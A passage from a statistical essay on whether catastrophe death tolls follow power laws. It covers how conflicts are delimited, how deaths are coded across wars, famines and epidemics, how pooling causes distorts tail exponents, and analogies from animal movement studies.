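Researchers can also build conflicts from individual battles. Kushwaha and Lee (2022), in *Discovering the mesoscale for chains of conflict*, did this for Africa from 1997 to 2019, using ACLED, a database of conflict reports. They divided the continent into cells and the period into short intervals, and linked neighbouring cells when fighting in one helped predict later fighting in the other. Each chain of linked battles counted as one conflict. With cells of about 1,000 km and intervals of about 1,000 days, nearly all of Africa became a single conflict. With the smallest cells and shortest intervals, the fighting split into many small conflicts.

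Kushwaha and Lee recommend a middle range, with cells of roughly 60 to 400 km and intervals between a week and a few months. Within this range, at least three quarters of the battles belong to a chain, and different conflict zones involve sufficiently different armed groups. They chose three quarters because it is halfway between half and all. That threshold is still a convention, but other researchers can see and vary it.

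*Emergent regularities and scaling in armed conflict data* (2019) applies a simpler rule to the same database, joining battles that lie within 140 km and a set number of days of one another. The exponent for deaths, alpha, stays near 0.65 as the permitted gap grows from 16 to 256 days. This is good evidence that the exponent can stay nearly the same under large changes in the definition of a conflict, at least for two decades of fighting in Africa.

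The exponent differs between single attacks and whole wars. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues, 2019) reports an alpha of around 1.5 for events within a war and 0.5 to 0.7 for the total deaths of whole wars.

Spagat and colleagues used a simulation to show that the two findings are compatible. For each of 1,000 wars, they drew an alpha from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a number of events from a lognormal distribution. They then generated the events, added up the deaths in each war, and fitted power laws to samples of 100 wars. The fits were good, and the fitted alphas clustered between 0.5 and 0.7. They attribute the heavier tail to wars that have both many events and an unusually high proportion of large ones.

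The simulated tail across wars is heavier because it mixes wars that differ from one another. If every war had an alpha of 1.5 and a similar number of events, the far tail of the totals would also have an alpha of 1.5, because an extremely large total would usually come from one extremely large event. But about 16% of the simulated wars have an alpha below 1. With 1,000 events that each kill at least one person, a war with an alpha of 1.5 kills about 3,000 people, while one with an alpha of 0.7 usually kills more than 30,000.

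A catalogue that lists some wars whole and others campaign by campaign mixes two levels of event that have different exponents. Event databases do something similar when they enter many deaths as one incident. Spagat and colleagues note that the Iraq Body Count database can record a month's bodies at the Baghdad morgue as a single entry. In another database, composite entries like this make up 36% of the events in Angola's civil war. Removing them raises the p-value of a power-law test from 0.14 to 0.81, where a higher value means less evidence against a power law. Some of that rise may come from the smaller sample, which makes any model harder to reject.

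### Three cases of joint causation

Cirillo and Taleb's death toll for the siege of Jerusalem includes famine deaths, while their tolls for some other wars count only direct military victims. There is a good case for including famine deaths, since besiegers use hunger as a weapon. But the siege then looks larger than a battle partly because the two tolls count different kinds of deaths.

Steinhardt lists the Taiping Rebellion (1851–1864) twice, once as a war and once as a famine. Deleting either entry would barely affect a curve fitted to all 85 events, but the choice of which to delete would determine whether the rebellion counts towards the tail for wars or the tail for famines. If both entries stay, anyone who adds the two tails together counts the same catastrophe twice.

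The cause of the rebellion is also unclear. *Decadal East Asian monsoon anomalies and implications for societal conflicts* links it to a monsoon anomaly between 1848 and 1859, the most extreme in 200 years. On this account, crop failures in an overpopulated country helped to trigger the war. The timing is suggestive, but the Qing government also faced a financial crisis, earlier rebellions and conflict over land. A compiler could reasonably attribute the deaths to the weather, the famine or the war.

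The conquest of the Americas is even harder to classify as one event with one cause. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) combined 119 regional estimates to get a population of 60.5 million in 1492. They estimate that six million people remained in 1600 and that 54.5 million had died, with an interquartile range of 39.0 to 72.4 million. They regard epidemics as the main cause, made worse by war, slavery and famine. At least eight major diseases arrived, and if each killed 30% of the remaining population, only about 6% would survive all eight.

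That total is a fall in population, not the number of people killed. Almost everyone alive in 1492 would have died by 1600 anyway, and part of the fall comes from children who were never born. Forced labour and displacement could reduce births without causing a corresponding number of deaths.

The relative importance of disease also varied by region. Livi-Bacci (2006), in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest*, argues that the Taínos of the Caribbean were close to extinction before smallpox arrived in 1518, and that civil wars were the main cause of decline in Peru during the first two decades of Spanish rule. The Guaraní of Paraguay flourished despite repeated epidemics. Other diseases may have contributed to the Taíno decline, since Koch and colleagues date the first outbreak on Hispaniola to 1497. But the three cases make it hard to attribute the whole collapse to new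 pathogens.

Estimates of the initial population affect the choice of cause. In *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe* (2003), Livi-Bacci notes that these estimates range from 8.4 million to 112.6 million for the whole continent. A higher figure implies a faster collapse, which favours epidemics as the explanation. His simple model of Hispaniola in 1502 assumes 150,000 inhabitants and 3,000 Europeans who each consumed three times as much as a local person. Feeding the Europeans and the workers they sent to the gold mines would take the equivalent of 36% of the food that everyone else needed. With 1.5 million inhabitants, the figure would be only 3%. A compiler who chooses a large initial population therefore both increases the death toll and makes disease look like the more likely cause.

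The size of a pandemic also depends on where its boundaries are drawn. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* treats smallpox in the Americas from 1520 to 1880 as one pandemic, but also reports that smallpox killed 5 to 8 million people within six months of reaching Mexico. If about 500 million people were alive at the time, the Mexican outbreak killed 1% to 1.6% of humanity and was short enough for Steinhardt's strict list. The whole population collapse up to 1600 comes to about 11% of humanity, but took a century.

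### The quality of the death tolls

Gaddy and Gargiulo, in *Can we estimate crisis death tolls by subtracting total population estimates?* (2025), examine a method that projects the population forward from before a crisis and backward from after it, then takes the difference as the number of deaths. Researchers have used this method to produce prominent estimates for the Black Death, the 1918 influenza, the Great Chinese Famine and the Rwandan genocide.

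Gaddy and Gargiulo use simulations and comparisons with better methods to test death tolls estimated by subtracting the population after a crisis from the population before it. They find that these estimates are often wrong by large and unpredictable amounts, because the toll is a small difference between two large numbers. If a crisis kills one million people in a country of 100 million, overestimating the initial population by 1% doubles the estimated toll. They conclude that when the data are good enough for subtraction, a more reliable method is probably available, and that otherwise the result is uninformative.

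Estimates of Japan's death toll from the 1918 influenza vary widely with the method used. Death registrations imply that less than 1% of the population died, whereas *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* estimates a population loss of about two million, or 3.6% to 3.7%. Including population data for 1918 lowers that estimate to 1.4 to 1.6 million. The registrations may well be incomplete, but the higher figure depends heavily on which years the model includes.

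Recent death tolls are also uncertain. Population Europe, a network of demographic research centres, reports an estimate of 115,000 violent deaths in the first two years of the Gaza war, with an uncertainty interval of 104,000 to 129,000. Officials had registered 67,160 deaths by October 2025.

Overstating death tolls distorts the rate of large events more than the tail exponent. If a compiler overstates every toll by a factor c, a power law keeps its exponent alpha, but the number of events above a fixed size grows by a factor of c^alpha. With an alpha of 1, tripling the tolls triples that number. The error is especially harmful when it affects only one cause. If epidemic tolls include every missing person while war tolls include only battle deaths, epidemics will appear to dominate the tail more than they do.

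### Three coding rules

In a hypothetical war, weapons kill 6 million people, famine kills 15 million and disease kills 9 million. Someone compiling the data could assign all 30 million deaths to the initiating cause, separate them by how people died, or give each cause a fractional share of the event.

| Rule | Entries in the catalogue | Events above 20 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating cause | One war of 30 million | 1 |
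| Mechanism of death | War of 6 million, famine of 15 million, epidemic of 9 million | 0 |
| Fractional shares | 0.2 of a war, 0.5 of a famine and 0.3 of an epidemic, each of 30 million | 1 |

Coding by initiating cause is the right choice for estimating how many deaths might follow from a new war, or how many lives preventing one might save, because it includes deaths from any famine or epidemic that the war causes. Its weakness is that the initiating cause has earlier causes, so the compiler needs a rule for how far back to go. For the Taiping Rebellion, the compiler could stop at the outbreak of fighting or go back to the failed harvests.

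Coding by mechanism is useful for planning food reserves or vaccines, or for studying how large epidemics can become. But it makes the catalogue misleading about total losses. In the example, 30 million people die in one connected disaster, yet the catalogue contains no event above 20 million. It is also rarely possible to use the records to divide deaths cleanly between hunger and infection, because hunger makes people more likely to die of infection.

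Fractional shares let the compiler divide responsibility for a catastrophe among its causes without counting it twice. The compiler should divide the event's weight in the count but keep its full death toll under each cause. Dividing the deaths would create smaller events that never happened, as coding by mechanism does. With divided weights, the three causes together still contribute one event above 20 million deaths.

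The shares can be arbitrary. If a famine would have killed nobody without a war, and the war would have killed few people without the famine, then preventing either would have saved most of the victims, and no percentage split of the deaths can show that. It is safer to try several sets of shares and see how much the tail changes.

Even established databases combine these rules. *Global, regional, and national age-sex-specific mortality for 282 causes of death*, from the Global Burden of Disease project, sorts sudden spikes in deaths into categories including conflict, natural disasters and outbreaks of infectious disease. "Natural disaster" describes what started the deaths, while "outbreak" describes how people died, so cholera deaths after an earthquake could fit either category.

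### Linked disasters

A war that spreads an epidemic is difficult to model because the two disasters are linked but are separate processes. Suppose there are two large wars and two large epidemics per century on average. If they were independent, a war and an epidemic would begin in the same year about once in 2,500 years. If wars instead trigger half of the epidemics, a combined disaster happens about once a century.

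Adding the separate rates then gives four catastrophes per century, although only three are distinct, and understates the largest losses. If each war and each epidemic kills ten million people, neither list contains a loss above ten million, but the one disaster per century that combines a war and an epidemic kills twenty million.

Merging wars and epidemics into one process would create a different problem, because epidemics also occur without wars, and better medicine could make wars less likely to trigger epidemics without making wars any rarer. A model needs separate rates for wars and for epidemics that start independently, plus the probability that a war triggers an epidemic, which may depend on the size of the war.

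A catalogue also provides less evidence when its events are linked. Cirillo and Taleb point out that the attack on Pearl Harbor and the Battle of France were not independent, which is why historians treat both as part of the Second World War. Listing them separately would add entries and make the standard error look smaller, even though the catalogue would contain no more independent wars.

Someone compiling a catastrophe dataset can record each component of a disaster separately, with its dates, its range of estimated deaths and a label for the larger event it belongs to. An analyst can then combine the components under different rules and check whether an apparent power law holds under each. The analyst needs the label to tell three linked disasters from three independent ones.

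## Testing whether a tail comes from one process or several

The usual test for a power law uses only the distribution of event sizes in the pooled catalogue, so a catalogue can pass whether one process produced the events or several. Distinguishing these cases requires further checks, most of which need the cause of each event as well as its size, and more events than historical catalogues contain.

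### The standard procedure

Clauset and colleagues set out the usual four-step procedure in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. One of their datasets, 211 blackouts in the United States between 1984 and 2002, shows how the steps work on a fairly short list. The size of a blackout is the number of customers it affected.

The first step is to choose the threshold. The analyst tries many thresholds, fits a power law to the events above each one, and finds the largest gap between the observed and fitted chances of an event exceeding a given size. The analyst keeps the threshold with the smallest such gap, which is called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The gap widens if the threshold is too low, because the smaller events don't follow the power law, or too high, because few events remain and chance matters more. For the blackouts this gave a threshold of 230,000 customers, plus or minus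 90,000, with 59 events above it. Clauset and colleagues tested the method on deliberately difficult artificial data and needed about 1,000 events above the threshold to locate it well.

The second step is to estimate alpha by maximum likelihood, which gives 1.3 ± 0.3 for the blackouts. Many researchers used to fit a regression line to a histogram on log-log axes instead. When Clauset and colleagues tried this on 10,000 artificial values with a true alpha of 1.5, they got 0.39 with bins of equal width and 0.19 with bins that widened with size. Both estimates had small standard errors despite being far from the true value.

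The third step tests the fit by simulation. The analyst draws many artificial datasets from the fitted power law, repeats the first two steps on each, and records the gap between the dataset and its fitted curve. The analyst fits each dataset separately because a curve fitted to data lies closer to the data than the true curve does. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets with a larger gap than the real one. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. The blackouts have a p-value of 0.62, so a power law is plausible for them.

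The last step is to compare the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal and the exponential. The analyst calculates how probable the data are under each distribution and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. For the blackouts, the lognormal fits slightly better than the power law and the exponential slightly worse, but neither difference is significant. These 59 events therefore can't show whether the tail is heavy or thin.

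That result is not unusual. Clauset and colleagues analysed 24 datasets, and 17 passed the simulation test. They could rule out the lognormal for only one of the 24, and that dataset also failed the power-law test. They point out that the choice between distributions matters most for extrapolation.

One useful alternative to a pure power law is a power law with an exponential cutoff, which bends down at large sizes, as a pool of thin-tailed processes does. It fitted clearly better than the pure power law for almost a dozen of the 24 datasets, including forest fires and earthquakes. But this comparison can only detect a bend that falls within the range of observed sizes.

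### What a good fit leaves open

The two invented catalogues used earlier to explain mixing, one with three exponential processes and one with two power laws, would both usually pass the simulation test if they were as long as a historical catalogue. Each true distribution differs from its best-fitting power law by at most about 0.03 in the chance of exceeding any size. A sample of 85 events drawn from a power law shows a gap of more than 0.10 about one time in ten, so the test would usually miss a difference of 0.03. With the threshold held fixed, the random scatter falls to 0.03 only at about 900 events.

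Even then, the discrepancy that counts in the exponential example, a gap of 0.03, comes from events only slightly above the threshold of 10,000 deaths. At ten million deaths the fitted line is hundreds of times too high, but the fitted and actual chances are both so small that they differ by less than 0.001. An analyst could therefore reject the power law because of a harmless misfit among the smaller events, or accept it despite a huge error among the largest ones.

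Terrorist attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2006 pass the test comfortably, with a p-value of 0.68, although many unconnected groups carried them out. Some researchers use such a fit to justify one common model, which goes further than showing that the pooled sizes are compatible with one curve. Failing the test doesn't prove that there are several processes either. Californian earthquakes fail it, and Clauset and colleagues find that a power law with a cutoff describes them better.

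### Separate exponents for separate causes

If the catalogue records causes, the analyst can fit a power law to each cause separately, using the same threshold for all. The fitted exponents will always differ somewhat. To test whether they differ by more than chance, the analyst can use a likelihood ratio test to compare a model in which all causes share one exponent with a model in which each has its own.

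For two causes with n₁ and n₂ events, separate exponents raise the log-likelihood by

n₁ ln(alpha₁ / alpha₀) + n₂ ln(alpha₂ / alpha₀)

where alpha₀ is the estimate from both causes together. The result is never negative, because the model with separate exponents is more flexible. If the causes really share an exponent, twice this gain exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose wars have an alpha of 0.50 and epidemics an alpha of 0.35. These exponents are illustrative, but the event counts, 33 wars and 15 epidemics, come from Steinhardt's longer list. The shared estimate of alpha is 0.44, and fitting separate exponents raises the log-likelihood by 0.68. Twice that gain is about 1.4, well below the 5% threshold of 3.84, and the p-value is 0.24.

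Standard errors lead to the same conclusion. The standard error of each alpha is alpha divided by the square root of the number of events, which gives 0.087 for the first cause and 0.090 for the second. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.125. The observed difference of 0.15 is only about 1.2 standard errors.

The two causes could still have different tails. If the true exponents were 0.50 and 0.35, a test at the 5% level with these numbers of events would detect the difference only about 22% of the time. A difference of 0.15 would equal two standard errors with roughly 66 events of each kind, and the test would have an 80% chance of detecting it with about 130 of each.

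The negative result is only weak evidence that the exponents are equal. It has a 95% chance of occurring if they are equal and a 78% chance if they are 0.50 and 0.35, so a forecaster who began with even odds between these two possibilities should end up only about 55% confident that they are equal. Yet the difference matters for forecasting large events, because the chance of exceeding a thousand times the threshold is 3.2% with an alpha of 0.50 and 8.9% with an alpha of 0.35.

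Reporting the range of differences that the data allow is more informative. Here the 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.40, which includes both zero and a very large difference. The comparison is almost pointless for very small groups. With Steinhardt's three natural disasters, for example, the standard error of alpha would be 58% of its value.

The test also assumes that each cause follows a power law, so it can miss a case in which one cause has a thin tail. It treats events as independent, even though some wars and epidemics are linked.

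### Raising the threshold and reading the top of the list

Another check is whether alpha changes as the threshold rises. A true power law gives the same alpha at every threshold, apart from random variation. The next table shows the average results for the two invented catalogues, each with 1,000 events above 10,000 deaths.

| Threshold (deaths) | Alpha, three exponentials | Events left | Alpha, two power laws | Events left |
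|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.05 | 1,000 | 1.25 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1.11 | 100 | 0.73 | 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.68 | 9 | 0.53 | 11 |

Alpha rises when the pool consists of thin-tailed processes and falls when one process has a heavier tail than the rest. So, unlike a single fitted exponent, this check can show which way an extrapolation is likely to be wrong. A fall is stronger evidence of mixing than a rise, because alpha also rises for a single lognormal process.

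The fall in the table would be clear, because the standard error at 100,000 deaths is only 0.09. The rise would be much harder to see, because the estimate of 1.68 at a million deaths has a standard error of almost 0.6. With 85 events instead of 1,000, about five to nine would remain above 100,000 deaths, and neither trend would be reliable. Analysts also use these plots to choose a threshold at the point where alpha levels off, but Clauset and colleagues consider this too subjective.

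A simpler check is to list the causes of the largest events. Eight of the 17 events in Steinhardt's strict list are famines, but none of the five that killed more than 2% of humanity is. If cause were unrelated to size, the chance of this would be 126 in 6,188, or about 2%. This is stronger evidence of a difference between causes than the comparison of exponents, even though the list is much shorter.

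The 2% figure exaggerates the evidence because the cut-off was chosen after the pattern was visible in the table. An analyst should decide how many top ranks to examine before looking at what caused each event. The ranking also depends on uncertain death tolls, so it is worth repeating the check with the lowest and highest published figures.

### Aphids that seemed to follow a power law

Ecologists face the same problem when they study how animals move, but they can collect many observations from each animal. Some have reported that animals perform Lévy flights, walks whose step lengths follow a power law. The main alternative is ordinary diffusion, in which step lengths have a thin tail, usually exponential.

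Mashanova, Oliver and Jansen (2009), in *Evidence for intermittency and a truncated power law*, analysed 65,068 data points on walking aphids and reported a power law with a cutoff. Petrovskii, Mashanova and Jansen (2011), in *Variation in individual walking behaviour creates the impression of a Lévy flight*, reached a different interpretation. They found that individual black bean aphids moved mostly by diffusion, but some moved much farther than others, and pooling their paths produced what looked like a Lévy flight.

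*A Tale of Two Tails* (Petrovskii, 2011) describes a test that tells the two possibilities apart using bouts, the periods for which an aphid keeps moving before it stops. The pooled durations could have a heavy tail because every aphid has the same heavy-tailed distribution, or because each has an exponential distribution with its own average. The test was to divide each duration by the average for that aphid's track and pool the results again. A heavy tail shared by all the aphids would have remained after this scaling, but the scaled durations followed an exponential distribution.

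They also compared the likelihoods of a shared heavy tail and separate exponentials. This comparison is biased towards the heavy tail for short tracks, but it favoured separate exponentials for tracks with at least five bouts. Together, the two checks are strong evidence that the pooled tail was an artefact.

A power law produced by pooling should also break down at large values. Petrovskii found that a power law fitted the distribution of average bout durations across aphids worse than an exponential did, while a stretched exponential, which falls faster than any power law, fitted almost perfectly. If the stretched exponential is right, Powers and Xu's result on mixtures implies that the pooled durations can't have a power-law tail either. Petrovskii similarly predicts that the distribution of how far animals spread should become thin-tailed again beyond a certain distance, because no animal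 is infinitely mobile.

An analyst could divide each death toll by the average for its cause and check whether the heavy tail remains. But in a small group, this division shortens the tail whatever the true distribution, because none of n events can exceed n times their average. Steinhardt's list has only three natural disasters, so none of them could have a scaled size above 3. With so few events, the method would tend to make even a real heavy tail look like an artefact of pooling.

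### Mussels that each had a heavy tail

Splitting the data by individual doesn't always remove the heavy tail. In *Lévy Walks Evolve Through Interaction Between Movement and Environmental Complexity* (2011), de Jager, Weissing and colleagues tracked young mussels crawling in tanks and concluded that the mussels perform Lévy walks with an alpha of about 1. The team's simulations suggested that this is the quickest way for mussels to form the clusters that protect them from waves and predators.

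Jansen, Mashanova and Petrovskii, who also wrote the aphid paper, disagreed in a comment published in 2012. They fitted six distributions to a corrected set of 3,584 steps. A mixture of three exponentials clearly fit best, and adding a fourth did not improve the fit. When they left out the mixtures, a power law with an upper limit fit best, as in the original analysis. A power law can therefore come out best in the last step of the standard procedure merely because the analyst didn't compare it with a mixture.

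The three exponentials had average step lengths of about 0.4, 1.5 and 14 millimetres. Jansen and colleagues suggested that the shortest steps were measurement error in mussels that weren't moving, the middle ones came from mussels wobbling their shells, and only the longest were real movement. When they removed all steps below 7.5 millimetres, a single exponential described the rest best.

De Jager and colleagues accepted that the mixture fitted better, but argued that differences between individuals didn't explain why. They fitted the tracks of the 12 mussels one at a time and found that a single exponential described most of them very poorly. A power law with an upper limit fitted much better, and a mixture of exponentials slightly better still. Most individual tracks already had a long tail, which suggests that each mussel switches between different kinds of movement. Changes in the surroundings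 couldn't easily explain the switching, because the tanks were bare and uniform. Variation between mussels may still have contributed to the pooled tail, since they differed a lot in how far they travelled.

A single recorded cause in a catastrophe catalogue can also contain several processes. For example, separating epidemics from wars would not reveal a mixture of plague, influenza and cholera within the epidemics.

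The dispute then turned to whether a mixture of three exponentials can count as a Lévy walk. Reynolds (2014), in *Mussels realize Weierstrassian Lévy walks as composite correlated random walks*, argues that it can. Reynolds bases this on a model in which each kind of step is about 7.5 times rarer than the one before and 5.4 times longer. The second kind should make up about 11% of all steps, close to the 9.9% in the fitted mixture. If this pattern continued indefinitely, it would give a power law with an alpha of log 7.5 / log 5.4, or about 1.2. Reynolds calculates that three or four kinds of step are enough to follow this power law over about two orders of magnitude, which covers the distances mussels normally need to search.

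The third kind of step fits the pattern less well. Its average length should be 29 times that of the shortest kind, but it is 51 times. Reynolds suggests that the data may contain a fourth kind, accounting for only about seven of the 3,584 steps, that the fit merged with the third. That is possible, but seven steps are too few to confirm it, and whether the power law continues depends on them. Forecasters face the same difficulty when they ask whether there is a larger and rarer kind of catastrophe than any on record.

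Later experiments showed that crowding among the mussels also affects the tail. *How superdiffusion gets arrested* reports that a power law fitted better than an exponential in 83% of individual tracks at the lowest density, while an exponential fitted better in 75% at high density. Pooling tracks from low and high densities would therefore mix two kinds of tail even if every mussel were identical.

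In other species, splitting the data by individual changes little. *Behavioral sequences across multiple animal species in the wild* reports how long meerkats, coatis and hyenas continue each behaviour. Every individual had a long-tailed distribution, either a lognormal or a power law with a cutoff, and the distributions were similar across individuals. *The Weierstrassian movement patterns of snails* compares pooled exponents for limpets with the averages of the individual exponents in four conditions, and the two differ by only 0.05 to 0.09. Pooling therefore doesn't always create the tail, and only fitting each individual separately can show whether it has.

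### Fitting a mixture without labels

When the catalogue doesn't record which processes produced the events, an analyst can try to infer them from the sizes alone. *Modeling and estimating skewed and heavy-tailed populations via unsupervised mixture models* (Bee and Santi, 2026) combines a lognormal for most of the data with a generalized Pareto distribution for the tail. Both components cover all sizes, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a threshold.

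They fit the model with the EM algorithm, which first uses the current estimates to calculate the probability that each event belongs to each component. It then re-estimates each component, weighting every event by its probability of belonging to that component, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

The method needs a lot of data. Bee and Santi simulated samples in which 10% of events came from a heavy-tailed component with an alpha of 2. With 500 events, the typical estimate of alpha was reasonable, at about 2.4. With 100 events, only about ten of which came from that component, the typical estimate implied that the tail had a maximum size and was not a power law.

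This error can occur even when a model fits the data well. In another simulation, Bee and Santi drew 500 events from a lognormal joined to an exact power law with an alpha of 2. Their mixture easily passed the goodness-of-fit tests, with an average p-value of about 0.6. It was also useful within the range of the data, where its estimate of the size that one event in 200 exceeds was only 14% too high. But the average estimate of the tail's shape again implied a maximum size, which a power law doesn't have, so the model was wrong about events beyond that range.

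The components also don't necessarily correspond to different causes. Bee and Santi applied their model to 6,773 car insurance claims and found that each of the 50 largest had a probability above 99% of belonging to the heavy-tailed component. The model could not clearly assign most of the other claims to either component. The largest claims end up in the heavy-tailed component because such sizes are very unlikely under the lognormal, which doesn't show that they had a different cause. Bee and Santi warn against drawing conclusions about groups from these probabilities alone. Fitting losses from internal fraud at the Italian bank UniCredit also required both components, although these losses all belong to one category.

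Nieto-Barajas (2026), in *Modelling heavy tail data with bayesian nonparametric mixtures*, also estimates the number of components, with a separate alpha for each. In a simulation with 500 events from two components, with alphas of 3 and 0.5, the model correctly gave two as the most probable number. But for 1,383 accident claims on Mexican federal roads in a single month, the most probable number was 14. Other assumptions about how readily components form gave 10 or 12, though with a worse fit.

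The 14 components reproduce the shape of the data, but they aren't evidence of 14 kinds of road accident. Each component is already a mixture, because Nieto-Barajas builds it by averaging gamma distributions whose λs follow a gamma distribution. Even a single component could therefore represent many thin-tailed processes. This construction extends the earlier calculation in which a pool of exponentials produced an exact power law.

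Every component in this model also has a power-law tail, so the model can't show whether the tail eventually becomes thin. It is more useful for detecting one heavy tail among lighter ones. A single component fitted to the Mexican claims gives an alpha of 1.11. In the full mixture, about 18% of the claims come from components with an alpha below 1, and those components determine the far tail. Nieto-Barajas considers that the two results agree, which is fair for most of the data, but they imply different chances of an extremely large claim.

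If a catalogue records causes, using them is better than inferring components from sizes. A mixture fitted without the causes is still a useful check. If its components match the recorded causes, that supports dividing the events by cause, and if one cause is spread over several components, it may need dividing further.

### A few bad records

What looks like a second process may also be a set of errors. Banks have studied this kind of problem because they must set aside capital for rare losses from fraud, failed systems and legal disputes. In *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006) describe the problems caused by models with an infinite average loss, such as a power law with an alpha of 1 or less. In *Applying robust methods to operational risk modeling*, Chernobai and Rachev warn that standard methods can give unreasonably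 high estimates of the average loss when data depart even slightly from a model's assumptions.

A few data-entry errors can make the estimated average loss infinite. Suppose a bank has 100 losses above its threshold and an estimated alpha of 1.2, which implies an average loss of six times the threshold. If someone enters three of the losses at a thousand times their true size, each error adds 6.9 to the sum of logarithms. The estimate of alpha falls to 0.96, which implies an infinite average. The simulation test would often miss the problem, because the gap between the corrupted distribution and its fitted power law is only about 0.06, and the test rejects the fit for a sample of this size only when the gap reaches about 0.10.

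A mixture model might assign the three errors to their own component, which an analyst could mistake for a rare process with enormous losses. Exaggerated death tolls in old chronicles could cause the same mistake in analysing a catastrophe catalogue.

Chernobai and Rachev recommend robust methods, which limit the influence of a few extreme values. These methods make sense for a bank that wants to describe its ordinary losses, but in a catastrophe catalogue they would give less weight to the events that matter most. Refitting the catalogue without each of the largest events in turn shows how much the fit depends on any one of them, but deciding whether to keep an event requires checking the evidence for its death toll. For Steinhardt's strict list, most of that checking concerns the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian.

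## What death tolls look like when each cause is fitted alone

Wars, epidemics and natural disasters all appear to have very heavy tails when researchers fit each cause separately. Most published estimates of the tail exponent alpha lie between 0.3 and 0.8, and any alpha of 1 or less implies an infinite average death toll unless something cuts the tail off. So pooling different causes can't be the only reason that catastrophe catalogues look heavy-tailed. But the separate fits are less certain than the published exponents make them look, and some tails seem to depart from a power law within the range of the data.

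### Natural disasters and famines

In *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016) fitted power laws to death tolls for 1900 to 2013 from EM-DAT, an international disaster database. They fitted one to each of four kinds of disaster and another to all disasters together. They report density exponents, so the last column subtracts one from each.

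| Category | Events | Total deaths | Fitted above | Density exponent | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 912 | 2,564,382 | 1,000 deaths | 1.51 ± 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Storms | 2,653 | 1,383,677 | 100 deaths | 1.65 ± 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Wildfires | 146 | 3,665 | 50 deaths | 1.51 ± 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Miscellaneous accidents | 1,062 | 62,822 | 100 deaths | 1.81 ± 0.12 | 0.81 |
| All disasters | 16,295 | 38,463,886 | 5,000 deaths | 1.48 ± 0.03 | 0.48 |

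The pooled tail is slightly heavier than any of the four separate tails, which could not result from pooling those four categories alone. With a common threshold, the average logarithm that determines alpha is a weighted average across the categories, so the pooled alpha must lie between the lowest and highest separate estimates. A pooled alpha of 0.48 requires at least one category with an alpha of 0.48 or less above 5,000 deaths.

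That category is probably one that Chatterjee and Chakrabarti did not fit separately. The four categories in the table account for only 10% of all deaths, and the rest come from floods, droughts, epidemics and several smaller categories. Wildfires contribute nothing to the pooled tail, because all 146 together killed fewer than 5,000 people. Miscellaneous accidents can contribute at most 12 events.

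Estimation error may also play a part. The estimate for all disasters differs from the one for earthquakes by only half a standard error, but from the one for storms by about four standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The error of 0.01 given for wildfires is too small to be a sampling error. At most 71 fires can have killed more than 50 people each, so the usual formula gives at least 0.06.

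A more serious problem is that the pooled line seems to predict too many disasters at the top of its range. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti don't report how many disasters exceed 5,000 deaths, but an error of 0.03 on an alpha of 0.48 implies about 256. If the line were right, we would expect 3.5 of those to have each killed more than 38.5 million people, which is more than all 16,295 disasters killed together. The chance of seeing no such event would be about 3%. This calculation is rough because it relies on a rounded error, but it suggests that the pooled tail bends down before it reaches the largest disasters on record.

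Earthquakes alone show a weaker version of the same problem. The fitted line predicts about two earthquakes that were each deadlier than all 912 combined, and under that fit the chance of seeing none is about 15%. Knopoff and Sornette (1995), in *Earthquake Death Tolls*, looked only at the largest earthquakes of the twentieth century and found a lighter tail, with an alpha of 1.0 ± 0.3. They also found that deaths per head of a country's population have a well-defined maximum, and concluded that extending the power law gives only an upper bound on the risk.

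Chatterjee and Chakrabarti also fitted three datasets on conflict and got alphas of 0.54, 0.63 and 0.64. Because these are so close to the exponents for natural disasters, they suggest that conflicts and disasters may share similar mechanisms. Similar exponents are weak evidence of that, and the events may not be comparable. One of the three datasets, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, has 1,957 entries for 1946 to 2008. In a later version of that dataset, Clauset and colleagues count 321 conflicts that lasted 1,833 years in total. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti are therefore almost certainly comparing single years of conflicts with whole earthquakes.

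No one seems to have published a power-law fit for famines alone, but Steinhardt's strict list allows a crude estimate. All eight of its famines killed between 1.2% and 1.7% of humanity, so their alpha above 1% must lie between 1.9 and 5.5. For the five epidemics on the same list, alpha lies between 0.57 and 0.75. Eight famines are too few to establish a thin tail, and the list leaves out any that lasted a decade or more. Still, famines are the best candidate for a cause with a much lighter tail than the pool.

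### Wars

Wars between states are the narrowest category that researchers have studied in detail. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) summarises a 2018 analysis of 95 such wars between 1823 and 2003. The 51 wars that killed at least 7,061 people in battle closely fit a power law with an alpha of 0.53 ± 0.07 (p = 0.78). The power law also fits the deadliest wars, since it implies an expected 0.8 wars at least as deadly as the Second World War and the data contain one.

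Clauset left out civil wars because they have different causes and include relatively few very large conflicts. Including them would have made the sample about four times as large. In *War size distribution*, González-Val (2015) pooled them and fitted 447 wars between 1816 and 2007: 95 between states, 190 within states, and 162 between a state and a foreign non-state group, mostly colonial wars. Alpha rose to 0.74 ± 0.11.

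Pooling made the tail lighter here, whereas mixing thin-tailed processes produces a spuriously heavy one. Someone who used the pooled alpha of 0.74 to forecast wars between states would expect too few giant ones. With that alpha, 0.6% of wars above the threshold exceed a thousand times the threshold, compared with 2.6% with the alpha of 0.53 for wars between states. The two estimates are only about 1.6 standard errors apart, so chance could explain the gap, but its direction agrees with the tendency of very large civil wars to de-escalate.

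Civil wars still vary enormously in size. Among the 264 that Clauset and colleagues plot for 1946 to 2008, the median is 684 battle deaths, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million people in battle from 1946 onward. Clauset and colleagues conclude that civil wars don't follow the same power law as wars between states, but their tail could still be heavy.

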